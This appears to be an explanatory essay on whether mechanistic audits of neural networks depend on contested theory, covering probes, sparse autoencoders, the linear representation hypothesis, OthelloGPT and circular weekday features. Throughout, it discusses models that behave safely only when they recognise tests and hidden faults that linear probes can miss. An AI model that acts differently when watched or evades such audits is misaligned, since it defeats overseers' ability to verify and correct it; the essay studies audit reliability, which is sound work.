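# Theory-ladenness of mechanistic audits of neural networks

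## What a mechanistic audit is and what it means to say that it presupposes a theory

A mechanistic audit uses the internal states or weights of one trained neural network, and not only its outputs, to judge what the network does and why. The network is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants and coding agents. Engineers choose the model's architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good. The result is a program that nobody wrote, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. People who must decide whether a particular model is safe to release want more evidence than a record of its answers, and an audit uses the field's methods to look for it.

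*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. Two models may give the same outputs on every test question while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also behave well in tests because its internal processing distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

Looking inside a network requires instruments, though, and philosophers of science have argued for more than a century that using instruments involves relying on theory. They call an observation or measurement *theory-laden* when how it is made, what it means or how reliable it is depends on theoretical assumptions. For neural networks, the theory would be a set of general claims, meant to hold across many networks, about how they represent information, compute or learn. If audits depend on such a theory,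 inspecting models one at a time does not avoid the need for it.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The activation at a late layer is the initial encoding of the input plus everything the earlier layers have added. Anyone with access to the model can copy these numbers, or change them partway through a run and let it continue.

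A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer that outputs a single number. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, and in image models some do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls a car detector that responded when wheel detectors responded below the car. He says that most neurons in the language models Anthropic's researchers first examined responded to an incoherent mix of words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

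A *feature* is something the network represents and may use, such as "this text is in French". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for an internal pattern in the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents. An auditor has to find out about both, and about which pattern represents which thing.

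An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and many researchers picture a feature as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features in this way. In its strong form, it covers all features, so an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength on the current input. Only the weak form, which covers some features but not all, has wide support.

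*Superposition* is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so the extra features could fit if their directions overlapped somewhat. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would take part in many features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

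If the directions do overlap, somebody has to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. Each unit has a direction *dᵢ*, and the autoencoder approximates *h* by a sum of terms *aᵢdᵢ* in which nearly all the strengths *aᵢ* are zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ |*aᵢ*|

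The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors, the right-hand term penalises using many units at once, and λ sets the balance. Each unit is called a *latent*. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and calls them features. This report distinguishes the two words because whether a latent matches a feature of the model is an open question in each case.

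### From recording to verdict

Audits have no settled form, but the work behind them follows a recognisable order. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. An audit adds a recording stage before these steps and a verdict after them.

Suppose a company has a code-writing model that behaves carefully in safety tests. The company wants to know whether this behavior depends on signs in the prompt that the model is being tested. More tests of the same kind will not settle this, since they may contain the same signs, so the company hires an auditor to examine the model's internals.

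The auditor collects five thousand prompts that look like safety tests and five thousand from ordinary programming work, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations. Saving every layer at every token would take a lot of storage, so the auditor saves only one layer in the middle of the network, at the last token of each prompt.

To decompose the saved activations, the auditor next trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from that layer, using a much larger body of text, and gets a dictionary of, say, 100,000 latents. Each saved activation becomes a list of a few dozen latents and their strengths (latent 4,112 at strength 3.1, latent 70,385 at strength 0.8, and so on), plus a remainder that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

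The auditor can't interpret the list until the latents have labels. To label a latent, the auditor gathers the passages on which it is most active and looks for a description that fits them. Because there are 100,000 latents, another language model does most of this work, which Amodei calls autointerpretability. Suppose latent 4,112 is active on exam questions, benchmark problems and the trick prompts that safety testers write. It would be labeled "text that looks like a test".

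The auditor then connects the parts to the behaviour. An *attribution method* assigns parts of an input or network a share of the responsibility for an output, and the auditor uses one to estimate how much each latent contributed to the model's choice of the safe answer over an unsafe one. The auditor checks this estimate with an *intervention*, which means changing an internal state and observing what happens to the output. In this example, the auditor sets latent 4,112 to zero on a test prompt, or replaces its value with the one it had on an ordinary prompt (replacing a state with one from another run is called *patching*), and lets the run continue. If the result contradicts the description, Sharkey and colleagues recommend improving either the decomposition or the description and trying again.

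Suppose that the safe answers survive the intervention. The auditor reports that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests.

That verdict is about the model as a whole, but the auditor changed only one latent, at one layer, on five thousand prompts that look like tests. The verdict therefore depends on three assumptions that the measurements don't establish: that latent 4,112 matches the feature by which the model represents tests, that the model doesn't also represent tests somewhere else, and that the prompts fairly represent what the model will encounter in use.

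A shorter route, which Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, starts from a concept the auditor already has and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. The auditor would train one to separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones, then intervene on the direction it had found. Getting from those results to a verdict would take as much further inference as on the longer route.

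### Auditing in place of theory

Audits are attractive because they seem to offer a way around a hard scientific problem. The substitution claim is that if we can read what a particular model does, we do not need a general theory of what such models do.

Amodei comes close to it. He complains that the debate over AI deception has had little to go on except "vague theoretical arguments" that training might favour deceit or the pursuit of power. Some readers find these arguments compelling and others find them laughable, and nobody can settle the dispute by catching a model in the act, because nobody can see what it is doing. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan", a checkup likely to find a wide range of problems, from tendencies to lie to weaknesses against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). He would bet strongly that interpretability will get that far within five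 to ten years of his essay, and he says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. Amodei wants the scan to work alongside the methods for training and aligning models, much as a doctor orders one MRI to diagnose a disease and another to follow the treatment. He hopes to replace only one kind of theory, predictions about what training tends to produce. He still makes claims about how networks represent things, and his essay explains and relies on superposition and sparse autoencoders. MRI also depends on theory, since a radiologist can trust the scan of a single patient only because physicists have a very good general theory of how hydrogen nuclei behave in a magnetic field.

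In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want mechanistic interpretability to serve as the "technical substrate" for private governance of AI through third-party audits, certification, insurance and the terms buyers write into contracts. A certifier would use standard intervention tests to confirm that a model's internal machinery still works as its maker says, and an insurer would price the risk from an analysis of how that machinery can fail. Both would rely heavily on readings of the model's internals. Yet the researchers take their notion of explanation from a formal theory, causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal account counts as a faithful summary of a complicated mechanism. They also warn that "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

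Neither work explicitly calls an audit theory-free. The nearest phrase is "Theory-Free Ideal", which two critics, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), borrow from the philosopher Mel Andrews in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use it for the hope that, given enough data, a network will become intelligible on its own terms, without any human theory, and they call this desire unfortunate. The pure form of the substitution claim is therefore easier to find criticised than defended. Amodei's proposal and that of Sengupta and colleagues fit a milder claim, which might well be true, that any theory an audit needs is modest enough, or easy enough to check on the model at hand, for auditors to proceed before anyone has a general account of neural networks.

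### Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn

The argument about instruments goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* starts from the physiologist Claude Bernard's rule that an observer should set theory aside during an experiment and record the facts with a free mind. Duhem grants that a physiologist can follow this rule, though with difficulty. A physiologist who cuts the root of a nerve and watches for movement can describe what happens without mentioning any view about nerves. A physicist cannot follow the rule, because he needs theory to adjust his instruments and interpret what they show. He works with the physical apparatus of glass and metal while reasoning about an idealised version of it. Duhem made this thesis a section heading in *La théorie physique* (2007 edition), to the effect that only theoretical interpretation makes it possible to use instruments.

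Duhem observes that physiologists, too, rely on theory as soon as they use a thermometer. They take on trust both the theories that justify its use and the theories that give the word "temperature" its meaning, because they suppose the physicist to be infallible. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder also relies on theory, but has no comparable authority to trust, because the people who built the instrument are still arguing about the theory behind it.

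Duhem pointed out that a failed test shows that something behind the prediction is false, but does not by itself show what. Newton's theory of light as a stream of projectiles, together with several other assumptions, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured it and found that it travels more slowly. Physicists who wanted to keep the projectiles could have changed one of the other assumptions instead. An auditor whose intervention gives an unexpected result faces the same difficulty. The decomposition may be bad, the label may be wrong, or the model may represent the property in a way that the method cannot detect.

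The phrase "theory-laden" comes from Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1965). Hanson imagines the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn from a hill. Kepler believes the earth moves around the sun, and Tycho believes the sun moves around the earth. The same light reaches their eyes and they could draw the same picture of it, yet Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson says that theory is part of seeing from the start, rather than an interpretation added afterward to a neutral image.

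In another of his examples, which is closer to an audit, two microbiologists look at a stained cell under a microscope. One sees a clot of debris left by poor staining technique. The other sees an organ of the cell, the Golgi body, and argues that everyone detects organs by staining, so there is no reason to single out this one as an artefact. Looking harder at the slide will not help them, because they disagree about the technique that produced it. Researchers disagree in the same way about whether latents are parts of the model or products of the autoencoder.

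Thomas Kuhn extended the point from the single observer to a community. A paradigm is the body of shared concepts, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field learn during their training. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn draws on psychological experiments to suggest that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself", and that what people see depends both on what they look at and on what their earlier experience has taught them to see. Mechanistic interpretability has at least the beginnings of a paradigm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists its main assumptions at the time: features are the basic unit of analysis, the weights connect features into circuits (groups of parts that carry out a computation together), and the same features and circuits recur from model to model. A researcher trained on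 these assumptions sees a network in terms of features and circuits.

Critics have objected that Hanson confuses what happens in the eye with how the mind interprets it, and that Kuhn relies too heavily on an analogy between changing one's theory and seeing an ambiguous drawing flip. These objections are fair, but they do little to show that audits are free of theory, because auditors don't perceive activations; they read numbers off a screen. Duhem's argument applies to those readings, and it doesn't depend on psychology. *Theory Laden*, a paper on the psychology of science, likewise argues that the debate focuses too narrowly on perception, since theory also affects what scientists attend to and how they produce and interpret data. It concludes that none of this makes scientific knowledge relative to the observer.

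### What depends on theory in a thermometer and in a probe

A measurement can depend on theory in three ways: in what the terms in the result mean, in what the person measuring chose to look for, and in whether the instrument is reliable. Writers on theory-ladenness often discuss these together, but each can lead to a different kind of error.

A nurse reads 38 degrees off a mercury thermometer. She sees the end of a silver thread next to a mark. To report this as the patient's *temperature*, she needs a concept from physics, that of a quantity that bodies in contact come to share and that differs from the amount of heat in them. This is a dependence of meaning on theory. There is also a dependence of selection, because she chose to measure temperature rather than something else on the strength of a medical theory that connects fever with infection. This comes close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia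 of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* discusses as salience. The third is a dependence of reliability, because the number is right only if mercury expands by nearly equal amounts for equal rises in temperature and the thermometer has had time to warm up. If mercury expanded unevenly, the thread would stop in the same place and the nurse would have no sign that the reading was wrong. A second mercury thermometer would have the same error, so she would need to check the reading against temperatures from some other source.

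A probe for deception computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts the sum into a probability that the model is deceiving its user. The auditor fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to a set of labelled examples.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the auditor counts a false answer as deception or also requires an intention to mislead. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open philosophical question whether current models have the mental states that lying requires. In practice, the labelled examples determine which definition the audit uses, often without anyone having thought about it.

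Selection is easy to see in a probe, since a probe for deception will not detect sabotage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that sparse autoencoders also depend on theory, though less visibly, because nobody specifies in advance what the latents should stand for. Using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are linear and that few of them are active at once. Using the popular TopK or JumpReLU designs means also assuming that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. They also cite a machine learning result that, in general, no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some prior assumption about how the data are structured.

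As for reliability, suppose the probe classifies 95 per cent of new examples correctly. This shows that the activations carry information about the property, at least for examples like these, but not that the model uses that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by Jacqueline Harding, hold that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and an intervention on the pattern can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first condition, and testing the other two requires interventions.

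A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. If no weighted sum of the activations separates deceptive from honest answers, the auditor may want to conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. This follows only if any representation of deception would lie along a direction in the activations. A successful probe doesn't require that assumption, because it has already found such a direction. A favourable audit consists mostly of findings that something is absent, so it depends more on theory than an unfavourable one does.

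### The argument, and where it can be resisted

Put together, these points give an argument against the substitution claim:

1. A mechanistic audit reaches its verdict by way of instruments, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution methods.
2. The readings of these instruments are good evidence about what the model does only if certain general claims about neural networks hold.
3. Those general claims are contested.
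4. So the verdict of a mechanistic audit rests on unsettled theory.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. The invented audit supports premise 2 by showing what kind of claim each stage introduces.

| Stage | What the auditor takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Recording | The chosen layer and token position hold the relevant information, and it does not lie spread over several layers |
| Decomposition | Features are directions, and few are active at once |
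| Labelling | What the model represents corresponds to something that people can put into words |
| Attribution and intervention | Shares of responsibility belong to separate parts, and the altered network still works in its normal way |
| Verdict | The parts examined account for the behaviour, on new inputs as well as on the ones tried |

On premise 3, Barez and colleagues say that the field rests on several core hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven". They discuss four: linear representation, superposition, the recurrence of the same representations across models, and a language model having better access to its own workings than an outside observer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that such assumptions are often implicit and calls for a mathematical theory that makes them explicit. However, "contested" covers a wide range of disagreement. Few researchers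 would now deny that some features are directions, but many deny that all of them are.

Somebody who wants to defend auditing has three places to push back, all of them at premise 2.

A mechanistic audit presupposes a theory even though researchers have perfect access to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how unusual this access is: researchers know every weight, can record every activation precisely and can repeat any experiment. Their recordings don't depend on a theory of the instrument, as readings from a mercury thermometer do, which makes audits of networks much better placed than, say, brain scans. But an audit's verdict is about features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as unseen entities that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles. So far, no one has been able to tell which features to posit from complete knowledge of the arithmetic.

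The pragmatic reply is that an instrument's record can justify trusting it, whatever the state of the theory. Doctors and brewers used mercury thermometers successfully for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or for some other practical goal. This reply is strong, but a record needs cases with known answers, and for hidden misbehaviour these come mainly from models in which researchers have planted the misbehaviour themselves. Relying on that record for natural cases assumes that success on planted cases carries over to them, which is another general claim about networks.

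The strongest reply in support of the substitution claim is that premise 2 overstates the case by requiring a general hypothesis. The auditor needs only this model to represent this feature as a direction, even if other networks do not represent features that way. The auditor may be able to test this local claim by finding the direction, pushing the activation along it, and checking whether the model behaves as expected. Where such a test is available, the auditor does not have to rely on the general hypothesis. But the test cannot be applied to something the auditor has not found, because there is no direction to push along. The auditor then needs another reason to think the search would have found it if it were there, and that reason usually comes from what researchers have seen in other networks. Whether case-by-case auditing can work without the general hypothesis therefore depends on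 how much local tests can cover.

### When the dependence does damage

Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is not yet a criticism, because all measurement depends on theory and people rightly trust thermometers. Duhem calls an experiment that uses a theory without trying to test it an "experiment of application". For example, someone who wants to light a bulb measures the battery's electromotive force with instruments that accepted theory justifies. Duhem sees nothing illogical in this. An audit is also an experiment of application, because the client wants to learn about a model rather than test the linear representation hypothesis.

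An audit's dependence on an assumption is a problem when experts dispute the assumption, the auditor has not checked it in the case at hand, and the verdict would change if it were false. If any of these three conditions is not met, the audit can still be valid.

Nobody contests the assumption that the saved numbers are the ones the network computed. The verdict would not hold without it, and the auditor probably never checks it, but there is no reason for concern. Superposition is contested, and the auditor has no simple way to check it. But Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so an auditor who is wrong about it may well reach the same verdict. Other assumptions are contested and would change the verdict, but the auditor has checked them. Suppose that setting latent 4,112 to zero had made the coding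 model careless on test prompts, and that the same change to other latents of similar strength had not. Whether or not other features in the model are directions, the company would then have evidence that the model's care depends on whatever latent 4,112 picks up.

The auditor's actual verdict is the bad case. It says that good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests, because removing one latent made no difference. But the model might also represent tests in another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues give this kind of warning about refusal, the tendency of a model to turn down harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Researchers dispute whether a model keeps such a representation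 in one place and one form, and the auditor has not checked whether this model does. If it does not, the verdict loses its support.

How much error would change a verdict depends on what the verdict is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while giving guarantees about a critical system requires a much more exact one. The coding company could accept a missed representation of tests if it planned to keep monitoring the model's work after release, but not if it planned to stop monitoring because of the audit.

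## Whether features are directions in activation space

Auditors treat a feature as a direction when they train a linear probe, delete a direction, or add a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the activation the same way on every input. The idea is older than current language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an early network, the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such findings depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogy questions in one benchmark but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

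### Versions of the hypothesis

The current form of the hypothesis comes mainly from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website. They think of networks as representing input features as directions in activation space, and warn that this claim is not trivial.

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, noticed that this wording leaves open how many features it covers. Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) introduced the distinction between the weak form, which covers "some or many" features, and the strong form, which covers all or nearly all. Smith considers the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features does not rule out nonlinear ones.

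The *linear subspace hypothesis* says that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. If so, deleting that subspace removes everything the activation holds about the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested this on verb number (singular or plural) and on opinions in restaurant reviews. Deletion removed most of the information about verb number and about some of the opinions.

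Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis a causal form. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and ask whether the differences between all such pairs share a direction, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Their theory ties the three together at the model's last layer, where a short calculation shows why directions matter. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final activation *h* by a vector *u* for each candidate and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For two candidates this gives

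log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h*·*u*(queen) − *h*·*u*(king) = *h*·(*u*(queen) − *u*(king))

The odds of "queen" against "king" therefore depend only on how far *h* lies along a single direction. This follows from how the model is built, so it needs no experiment to establish it. The same reasoning does not extend to earlier layers, because further non-linear processing separates them from the output. Yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments show the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and that several of the known exceptions come from the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

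Park and colleagues also had to decide how to measure angles. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix and adjusting the token vectors to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra. A probe that worked before the change has a counterpart that works after it, but two directions that were at right angles may no longer be. Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" picks one of these equivalent descriptions, in which concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Their experimental results were consistent with this, but later work weakened the evidence by showing that even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis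 is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that an experiment could refute. Whoever makes a claim must name the model *M*, the location *l* inside it, the feature *f* and the set of inputs *D*. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation at that location on input *x*, and *y*(*x*) the correct value of the feature. The model has formed a linear representation of the feature if there are a matrix *W* and a constant *b* for which

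average over *D* of loss(*W h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong the reading is, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will tolerate. The claim that the model *uses* the representation is separate, and it holds if a specified intervention on the representation changes the output as expected from the feature's meaning.

By this standard, the claim that language models represent truth linearly is too vague to test. An example of a claim that could be tested and found false is that a linear probe at layer 15 of a given model labels a given set of 5,000 statements as true or false with under 5 per cent error.

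### Othello and exclusive-or

A small transformer called OthelloGPT shows why the claim has to specify the feature. It was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a non-linear probe could reconstruct the board from the model's activations but that linear probes did badly. This looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis that features are directions.

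In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg examined the same model with different labels. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 62 per cent of the time at the earliest layer and no more than 75 per cent at any layer. Always guessing the most likely state of each square would have scored 61.8 per cent. When they instead labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move, the linear probe scored 91 per cent at the earliest layer and over 99 per cent at the later ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures.

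The move number determines how the two sets of labels correspond. On odd-numbered moves black discs are "mine", and on even-numbered moves white discs are. Let *x* be 1 if a disc is mine and 0 if it is yours, and let *y* be 1 on odd moves and 0 on even ones. The disc is white when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1. This relation is *exclusive-or*, or XOR, the standard example of something a linear probe cannot read.

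To see why, suppose that a probe *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b* is above zero for white and at or below zero for black. The two white cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), require *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. The two black cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), require *b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. Both sums cannot be true, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four points wrong. Three is possible: *x* + *y* − ½ fails only on (1, 1). (The 75 per cent in the Othello experiment is not this limit, since that probe also had to recognise empty squares.)

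Suppose the code-writing model from the invented audit has a hidden fault. It writes careless code if the customer is new or if nobody will review the work, but not if both are true. The auditor probes a layer that represents these two conditions as separate directions and contains nothing else relevant. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear probe for "about to write careless code" can be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and ordinary training may well produce one that does no better than chance. The auditor would report that this layer contains no clear sign of the fault, even though the two conditions determine whether the fault will occur and a later layer only has to combine them. Let *x* and *y* be 1 when the first and second conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. Once the model has computed the product *xy* and stored it along a third direction, a linear probe works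 perfectly, because *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is 1 in the careless cases and 0 in the others.

A non-linear probe reached 98.7 per cent on black and white discs, but it is not a simple remedy, because it could have computed the exclusive-or itself from facts the model stored separately. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in 2019 that, in general, a flexible probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network represents. They proposed *control tasks* to measure how much of a probe's success comes from its own capacity to learn.

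Nanda and colleagues also warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. Squared distance may be the more natural quantity for the model, since it appears in the law of gravity. An auditor who finds that a feature is not linear may therefore just have chosen the wrong feature.

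### Information that a model holds but may not use

Probes show that a representation has formed. To test whether OthelloGPT used its representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations along the probe's directions to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the shift and 0.10 with it. Shifting the activations towards "empty" removed a disc from the representation just as effectively.

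This is about as good as evidence for a linear feature gets, but it shows an auditor only that the model uses the feature, not that it depends on that feature alone. From about the middle of the game, the model had often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. Interventions on the model's board representation still worked at this stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves and that a simpler one may contribute late in the game.

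Conversely, a model can have a representation that doesn't visibly improve its performance. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear internal representation of the days of the week in GPT-2, an older language model. Yet GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?", about as many as random guessing would get right.

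### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents by direction and looked at the shapes that activations formed within each group. In GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

Any two-dimensional shape might be a pair of one-dimensional features seen together. One proposed condition for a true two-dimensional feature is that no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split, because each is a separate quantity. Position on a circle does not split, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

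Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. To test whether the models used the circle of days, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on it and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle on the circle.

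Seven days divide the circle into steps of 360/7, or about 51 degrees. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days run anticlockwise, the step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is (−0.85, 0.19). All the steps have the same length, but each points about 51 degrees further anticlockwise than the one before, so no single steering vector can move every day to the next. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Wednesday gives a point that is still closest to Wednesday, and adding it to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday.

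A common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one activation from the other in each of many pairs and average the differences. An auditor who did this for all seven pairs of consecutive days would get exactly zero, because the seven steps lead back to the starting point. The auditor would naturally conclude that the model does not represent which day comes next, although the model can use the circle to calculate it. The correct operation is a rotation, in which multiplying by one 2 × 2 matrix moves every day forward by one.

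In the plane of the circle, a linear probe can pick out any single day or run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, because a straight line can cut them off from the rest. It cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the other days, because they are not neighbours. If a model misbehaved only on those two days, an auditor who used a linear probe on that plane to look for the trigger would miss it.

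The circle refutes the version of the linear representation hypothesis that says every feature is one-dimensional, but it is compatible with the version that says every feature occupies a small flat subspace. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in that second sense. Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, "which day is it" is also a linearly represented feature, since a linear map can recover the day's position. The steering vector fails, however, and auditors rely on the same hypothesis to justify using both linear maps and steering vectors.

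An auditor can sometimes predict this failure. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. The vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour lay well apart along the resulting vector. The seven steps around a circle point in seven different directions, so an auditor who compared their directions would have had reason not to trust the average.

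### Codes that depend on size

A feature represented as a circle still has its own subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks in which features do not have their own subspaces. They studied gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single state. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order.

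The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same space and marked each symbol's position by its scale. Similarly, the number 3.72 contains the digits 3, 7 and 2 at three different scales, and isolating the 7 requires subtracting the 3 first, because multiplying the whole number by a constant does not separate the digits. The network likewise outputs the symbol with the largest scale, reads it back in, subtracts it from its state and goes on to the next. The researchers call this an onion representation.

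To find out which code a network used, they tried to change one symbol in its memory and checked whether it then repeated the altered sequence. One method assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, another assumed a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and a third assumed the onion. The results varied with the number of units in the network's state:

| Units | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Onion |
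|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

An auditor who knew only linear methods would conclude that the 64-unit network does not store the sequence, even though it repeats 97 per cent of sequences perfectly. An ordinary non-linear probe, which Csordás and colleagues trained to read all the symbols at once, failed as the linear probe did. The only probes that succeeded read the symbols one at a time, removing each before reading the next.

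The onion method also works on the largest networks in the table, even though they keep each position in its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because all the networks close their input gates in order as they read, which lets a method based on scale imitate the real mechanism. So an intervention can succeed even when the auditor is wrong about how the network encodes information.

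The result is a sound counterexample to the strong form, but it comes from tiny networks of an outdated type. The task also suits the onion code unusually well, since the network never needs the symbols out of order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for such codes in transformers, but they argue that large language models may also be under pressure to compress, because they must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

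### How much room linear storage leaves

A later mathematical result bears on that argument from lack of space. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many neurons a layer needs to store *m* features linearly when at most *k* are active at once. They first split the hypothesis into *linear representation*, the claim that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and *linear accessibility*, the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from that sum.

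Results from the 2000s show that about *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough to represent *m* features, with at most *k* active at once, if any decoding method is allowed. If a linear probe must be able to read every feature, Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) neurons, and that *k*² log *m* is enough. Doubling *k* thus roughly doubles the requirement in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. In both cases the requirement grows only logarithmically with *m*, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, as long as few are active at a time. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks do this.

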